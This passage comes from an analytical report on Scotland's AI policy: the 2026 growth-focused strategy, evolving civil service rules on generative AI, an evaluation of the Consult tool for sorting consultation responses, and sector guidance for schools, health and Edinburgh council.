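Wright and Darot did not list generative AI among the causes, though it contributed to some of them. In 2021 small firms usually needed data and specialists to use AI, so a national campaign for adoption would have reached few of them. After ChatGPT they needed only a subscription. Ministers were also worried about competition, which was largely over generative AI and the data centres it requires, including a planned £15 billion project in North Ayrshire. Members of the Scottish Parliament who investigated AI and the economy were struck by how fast things had changed in the three years since ChatGPT, according to the Parliament's *Findings from the Committee's inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish Economy*.

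The timing suggests that ChatGPT did not by itself cause the turn to business. McKee and the Alliance first responded to it by insisting on the original values, and the turn came a year or more later. The European Union responded to the same technology by placing legal duties on the companies that provide general-purpose models. When the Scottish Government made its case for a new strategy, it began with an outside estimate that AI could add more than £23 billion a year to Scotland's economy by 2035, with the right investment. It then cited slow adoption by business and the strain on public finances. Generative AI probably made mass adoption practical and falling behind more damaging. But the decision to put growth first was political, and a different government could have chosen differently.

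### The 2026 strategy

In its 2026 strategy, the Scottish Government aims to use AI to produce "responsible growth" across the whole economy and society. The main adjective, "responsible", now describes the growth that AI should bring, whereas the adjectives used in 2021 described the AI that Scotland would make and use. FutureScot's *Artificial intelligence could add £23bn to Scotland's economy by 2035* reported that at the launch Kate Forbes, the deputy first minister, spoke of turning Scottish innovation into "more businesses, jobs and investment".

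The details still include much of the earlier programme. The Scottish Government reaffirmed the OECD principles and promised that by 2027 there would be a national programme to listen to people's concerns, open access to learning about AI, and a framework for its safe and ethical use in health and social care. By 2031, it wants people to understand where public services use AI, what it can and cannot do, and how it may influence decisions. This is close to what Living with AI tried to teach, but the aim now covers the whole population.

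The Scottish Government now also treats trust as a way to increase AI use, however. It wants "further and faster adoption" and says the public sector should take part because it can be a customer for AI companies and because its responsible use of AI will build the trust that adoption needs. This is reasonable, since a technology people do not trust will spread slowly. But if a government values trust mainly as a means to adoption, it may be tempted to measure success by how many people use AI, even when some of them have good reasons not to.

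The list of risks has changed too. Of the Alliance's 2023 concerns, it still includes privacy, and it covers bias and inequality mainly as a risk to women. It has no separate entries for misinformation, malicious use or harm from incorrect decisions, although generative AI has made the first two easier. New entries cover jobs, energy, water and a shortage of Scottish computing capacity, which is a risk to competitiveness more than to citizens. The government said it had not identified every risk. Patrick Harvie of the Scottish Greens had earlier told parliament that the 2021 strategy had "little to say about risk", according to FutureScot.

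AI Scotland, the programme that replaced the Alliance's work, reflects the new priorities. The government leads it with The Data Lab, the technology trade body ScotlandIS and the public agencies that support business. One of its first jobs is to expand the adoption programme for smaller firms, which had already engaged more than 500 businesses using about £1 million of public money. The Scottish Government plans to appoint AI champions, business leaders and technical experts to AI Scotland's Expert Advisory Board. The Alliance had a Community Advisory Group to guide its public engagement, but the plans for the new board mention no equivalent members.

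By autumn 2026 new ministers were in charge, and they sounded more cautious than the strategy. In October, the headline of Holyrood's *Alyn Smith* (2026) gave the innovation minister's view as "Some AI hype is overblown – and some of it isn't". On 24 November the public finance minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, told a conference in Edinburgh that people were "rightfully concerned" and that the government had to "take the public with us" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *We need to take the public with us on AI*). She promised to listen, take the time to get it right, and make sure communities with data centres benefited from them.

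Goodlad also attributed part of the concern to misinformation, much as the Alliance had blamed the media in 2023. But she was speaking after a protest by 6,000 people in Edinburgh, as opposition to data centres grew among environmental groups and trade unions. They object to particular buildings and the power those buildings need, so a clearer account of AI's benefits may not change many minds.

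## Guidance on generative AI for public sector staff

### Rules from London

The Scottish Government at first relied on UK guidance for its own staff. In answer to a freedom of information request in 2023, it said that it followed the draft UK guidance for civil servants on generative AI and would consider issuing its own "if it becomes necessary". This was reasonable, since its officials belong to the same civil service as those of the UK Government.

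The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* encouraged officials to explore the tools and asked them to consider "three Hows": how the system will use the question, how the answer can mislead, and how the technology operates. Officials could ask a chatbot how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, as long as the question did not reveal a policy interest that was not yet public and they checked the answer elsewhere. They could also use a chatbot to summarise a published article for a briefing. They could not use a public chatbot to draft a paper on a new policy, because they would have to type in the policy first. Anyone who used a chatbot's text had to cite the tool in a footnote.

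The UK Government published this guidance in June 2023 and replaced it in January 2024 with a fuller *Generative AI Framework for HMG*.

### The 2025 staff rules

By February 2025 the Scottish Government had its own page of guidance on generative AI on the staff intranet. *Information on Deepseek use* (Scottish Government, 2025) says the page "complements the UK Government guidance" and confirms that it covered the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as well as ChatGPT. In April officials released the text and said it was "the only guidance issued to staff on this topic" (Scottish Government, *Guidance on the use of ChatGPT or AI large language models*, 2025).

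*Civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025) quoted much of the page, which The Herald had obtained. Staff could experiment with different AI tools, but could enter only information they would be happy to share with a member of the public. This ruled out sensitive information such as an embargoed press release, campaign material or the text of a ministerial announcement. They also could not use terms that could hint at future policy or government thinking. They had to check every fact, since there was no other way to tell a correct answer from a hallucination. Before paying for a tool, they had to consider whether it adequately protected what they typed.

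The 2021 strategy lacked this kind of advice. A clerk could follow the guidance without training in AI, but it was quite restrictive for anyone who works on policy, because much of that work is confidential until a minister announces it.

### The driving age of 12

The page's example of a question staff should not ask was what would happen if the government lowered the driving age to 12. Its reason was that generative AI "works like a giant database", so the question would link the Scottish Government with the idea of driving at 12, and similar text could then appear in other people's results.

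That is technically wrong. A database stores records and returns them on request, but a language model does not store an official's question, so someone who asks about Scottish driving law a minute later gets an answer from the same unchanged model. The UK guidance had correctly described such tools as choosing words by probability. Even if the provider later trained a new model on the conversation, one odd question among billions of messages would be unlikely to affect what other users see. A long and distinctive passage, such as a leaked press release, would be a somewhat greater risk.

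The mistake undermines the rule about checking facts. People expect a database to return what someone put into it, so an official who thinks of a chatbot as a database may check whether an answer is out of date, but not whether the report it cites exists.

The caution can still be right for the simpler reason that the message leaves the government. Suppose an official working on an unannounced charge for a public service asks a free chatbot what objections to expect. The provider now holds a message that connects a government user with the plan. Even if the model never repeats it, a hacker could steal the message or a court could order the company to hand it over. The official could instead ask what researchers have found about similar charges in other countries, which reveals less but will probably produce a less useful answer.

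VisitScotland, the national tourism agency, explains the risk better in its own policy, warning staff that a provider may train its model on what they enter, which could then appear in answers to other users. Staff must therefore opt out of training before they use an approved tool.

### Copilot Chat and the advice for writers

A business contract can reduce some of these risks, and the Scottish Government moved its staff towards Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which came with its existing software. By July 2025 the tool was part of their standard IT. The Scottish Government's *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector* (2026) called it the "preferred Generative AI corporate tool for general purposes".

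It was less clear what information staff could put into AI tools. In an October 2025 answer, the Scottish Government said that AI must not be used to process personal data, but added that this "may be shifting" because of a Copilot pilot and that limited use might be possible under strict conditions. It also said it had not separately assessed AI's effect on its workforce. It knew of no jobs that AI had replaced, but it did not collect data on this.

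The most practical advice is in the Service Manual, where the Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)*, an undated page for people who write for the public, explains how to get a usable draft. Its example prompt asks for instructions for a disabled parking badge to be rewritten as short numbered steps in plain English. An improved version limits sentences to 20 words and describes the reader, a busy parent. The page advises writers to supply relevant facts and tell the model to answer "I do not know" when it is unsure. That may help, but a model's wrong answers can sound confident, so writers must still check the result against trusted sources.

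The page rules out using generative AI with personal, sensitive or unpublished information, for legally complex or policy-critical content, or for any task where the writer cannot check the answer. Writers are also asked to keep their prompts and outputs and to be open about having used a model. If staff follow this advice, the government will have better records of chatbot use than it had in the first three years after ChatGPT.

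### What is known about everyday use

The earliest figures barely measure how much staff used ChatGPT. The Scottish Government's *ChatGPT website access* (2023) lists 53 visits from its networks between 9 February and 11 August 2023, 40 of them in February and none after June. But the requester had asked about the page on which OpenAI announced ChatGPT. The chatbot had a different address, so the count leaves out anyone who went straight to it. The government also deleted its web logs after six months, so the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release were already missing. The Scottish Government reported separately that nobody had installed ChatGPT on its devices, but ChatGPT runs in a browser and doesn't need to be installed.

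Three teams had spent only £154.45 on ChatGPT by the end of January 2024, according to the Scottish Government's *Money spent on ChatGPT and Other AI programmes* (2024), while others used free versions of AI tools. By July 2025 the total for four ChatGPT subscriptions and one to Synthesia, which generates videos, was still only £1,581.67 (Scottish Government, *Subscriptions to paid Artificial Intelligence (AI) services*, 2025). Teams bought these subscriptions on local purchasing cards without involving procurement staff, and a later Scottish Government review confirmed that there was no contract for them.

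The uses officials disclosed were also minor. In 2023 health officials asked a chatbot whether their research on recruiting staff in remote areas had missed anything important, and its answer matched their initial findings. Finance officials tested chatbots for desk research on organisational change. The Scottish Government's *Documentation regarding AI usage* (2024) records two draft slides on perceptions of Scotland and its strengths in renewable energy, and suggestions that helped staff prepare a workshop on the safety of women and girls on public transport. Two other teams had not put any of ChatGPT's output on the official record.

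These seem sensible ways to use an unreliable tool, because staff mostly had their own research to compare with the answers. But agreement between the two is only weak confirmation, since the model may have been trained on the same published material that staff had read.

In March 2025 New Scientist reported that Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, had used ChatGPT for policy advice, and people began to ask whether Scottish ministers did the same. The Scottish Government issued no new guidance, saying that it already had a "well-established position". In July it said that ministers "have confirmed they do not use LLMs (AI tools) for Government business". Their special advisers said the same about AI in general, according to the Scottish Government's *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* (2025).

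There is no evidence that either statement is false, but there is little evidence to check them against. The Scottish Government had said in April 2025 that it logged attempts to reach AI websites but not users' prompts or the responses. The ministers' statement also covers only their own use, so it does not rule out officials using a chatbot to prepare briefings that ministers then read.

Ministers also seem to have had little involvement in the rules. In response to a request for any records since November 2022 of ministers discussing advice to the public sector on generative AI policy, the Scottish Government said in January 2026 that it held no records of ministers providing such advice. It added that the use of generative AI inside the government was "generally considered an operational matter". That is a fair description of choosing which chatbot staff should have on their computers,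 but it is less convincing when applied to whether a public body may use one to help decide who gets a service, which is surely a matter of policy.

### The Consult trial

There is much better evidence on Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to government consultations. The Incubator for AI, a UK Government team, built it, and the Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. According to the UK Government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the consultation had six open-ended questions and received more than 2,000 responses.

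Consult first identified common themes across the answers to each question. Four Scottish officials discussed the proposed themes and had engineers merge, split or reword them. A language model then assigned themes to each answer, and six officials checked each assignment and corrected it where necessary.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found):

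F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is about 0.67. The evaluators averaged the scores over all answers with themes and set the result beside an earlier evaluation in which two people had sorted the same answers:

| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
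| Consult and a Scottish reviewer | 60% of answers | 0.76 |
| Two human reviewers, earlier evaluation | 62% of answers | 0.81 |

Consult therefore agreed with human reviewers nearly as much as people agree with one another. The comparison probably overstates Consult's performance, though, because the Scottish reviewers saw its choices before making their own, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. The evaluators also belonged to the organisation that built the tool.

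The order of the themes, which matters more to policymakers than exact counts, changed little. On average, themes moved by 1.25 places or less on every question. But on four of the six questions one theme moved by four or five places, and on a fifth Consult reversed the top two. The UK Government's description, "nearly identical", fits the overall pattern but overstates the match for some themes.

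Consult was poor at noticing that a theme was missing. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers were partly responsible. They later found that many of these answers fitted themes that were on Consult's original long list but not on the final one, and they thought they should have changed the AI's themes less.

Officials said Consult saved them a lot of time, and half of the checks took 23 seconds or less. But Makinson and colleagues did not time the same job without Consult. They also concluded that the process for agreeing themes was too demanding to repeat in that form. Jenni Minto, then Scotland's public health minister, said Consult had let officials turn to the policy questions sooner while "remaining confident" that they had heard respondents' strong views.

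That confidence came partly from officials having checked every answer. The UK Government plans to drop this step for major consultations and let officials search and filter the results instead. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to check fewer answers, but only once they could trust the sorting more. Without full checking, officials might never see an unusual objection that Consult puts under the wrong theme.

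### The August 2026 guidance

Until 2026 the Scottish Government's rules were mainly for its own staff. The guidance it added to the Service Manual in August is for the whole public sector, and Fairless stressed that it was for policy teams and senior leaders as well as digital specialists. It covers generative AI, systems that make predictions, and AI in products from outside suppliers.

The first step is to decide whether AI is necessary. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* asks staff to define the problem, work out who would benefit and consider whether something simpler would do. It states that "Choosing not to use AI can be the right decision", a line highlighted in Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026). This usefully balances the 2026 strategy's call for faster adoption.

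Under the Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, people remain responsible for decisions. Where AI could affect individuals or services, there must be "meaningful human review" by someone who can understand, challenge and override the output. Public bodies must also be able to explain why they use AI, how it contributes to decisions and what safeguards they have. Before buying a product, they should involve procurement staff early and check whether the supplier can explain how the system works, how it was tested and how its risks are monitored (Scottish Government, *Procure AI products and services*).

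The 2025 rules covered what one person should type and check, while the new guidance covers whether an organisation should use AI at all and who is accountable for the result. The new guidance also sets a broader standard for accuracy, requiring outputs to be reliable, accurate enough for their purpose and appropriate for the people they affect, and staff to consider bias. A team that follows its procurement advice would find it hard to put a chatbot subscription on a purchasing card without telling anyone, as teams did from 2023. The 2025 rules and the page for writers are more useful on confidential information, though, because they give examples of what to leave out.

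The instruction not to rely on AI "where decisions cannot be explained or properly reviewed" is the hardest part of the guidance to apply, because nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular sentence. The Scottish Government allows for this by asking staff to understand how a system produces its outputs "where possible", which leaves human review as the main safeguard. But the principles do not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. Twenty-three seconds may be enough to check the theme of a consultation response, but not a recommendation about someone's care. Fairless said that the government would add to the guidance over time, and a worked example of proper review would be a good first addition.

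### Schools, health and one council

Teachers waited longer than civil servants for national advice. In the foreword to the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, the teaching union EIS recalled that ChatGPT immediately made teachers worry about whether coursework was the pupil's own. The education secretary and the union agreed in March 2025 to work towards guidelines and published them a year later (Holyrood, *Schools given new guidance of use of AI in the classroom*, 2026), more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

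The guidance has no legal force. AI may help with planning and administration, but it must not make decisions for teachers or schools. Councils should approve the tools. Computer Weekly's *Scottish government publishes AI guidance for schools* also describes a checklist for judging whether a tool is suitable. According to the guidance, leaving teachers to work out AI for themselves had created a "considerable risk".

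Health and social care still had only interim guidance in August 2026. In *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health*, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) wrote to health boards and councils on behalf of the NHS and local government while work continued on a full framework. They asked each organisation to make a group with the right expertise responsible for AI's risks and benefits, and to keep assessing each system's risks until it is retired. They also wanted trade unions involved early.

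Some GP practices and council social workers were already using AI scribes, which listen to a conversation and draft the notes, before policy had caught up. A hallucination in those notes could put a symptom that the patient never mentioned into a medical record. In their letter, McLaughlin and colleagues told organisations to keep human oversight, agree with suppliers who is liable for errors, and check whether the tool's functions make it a medical device. They also referred organisations to the public's views on scribes, which the government had gathered with the Alliance. This is modest evidence that the Alliance's health panel reached decision-makers, although McLaughlin and colleagues do not identify a rule that the panel changed.

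Edinburgh's council has gone further than the national guidance. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (Brown, 2026) requires a Data Ethics Board with an independent chair to consider each AI proposal twice, before and after checks on privacy, security and equality, and to review every approved system at least once a year. Staff must label AI-generated content and may not put personal data into public chatbots. They cannot, for example, ask an unapproved tool to draft a letter that includes a resident's name and address, or use an app on their own phone to summarise a work meeting.

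The policy took eighteen months to go from first draft to committee approval in March 2026, and parts of it are still unclear. One clause lets staff generate images with the necessary approvals, but another bans the use of generative AI for "any creative, artistic, or cultural outputs", so staff who want a picture for a poster would have to ask which clause applies.
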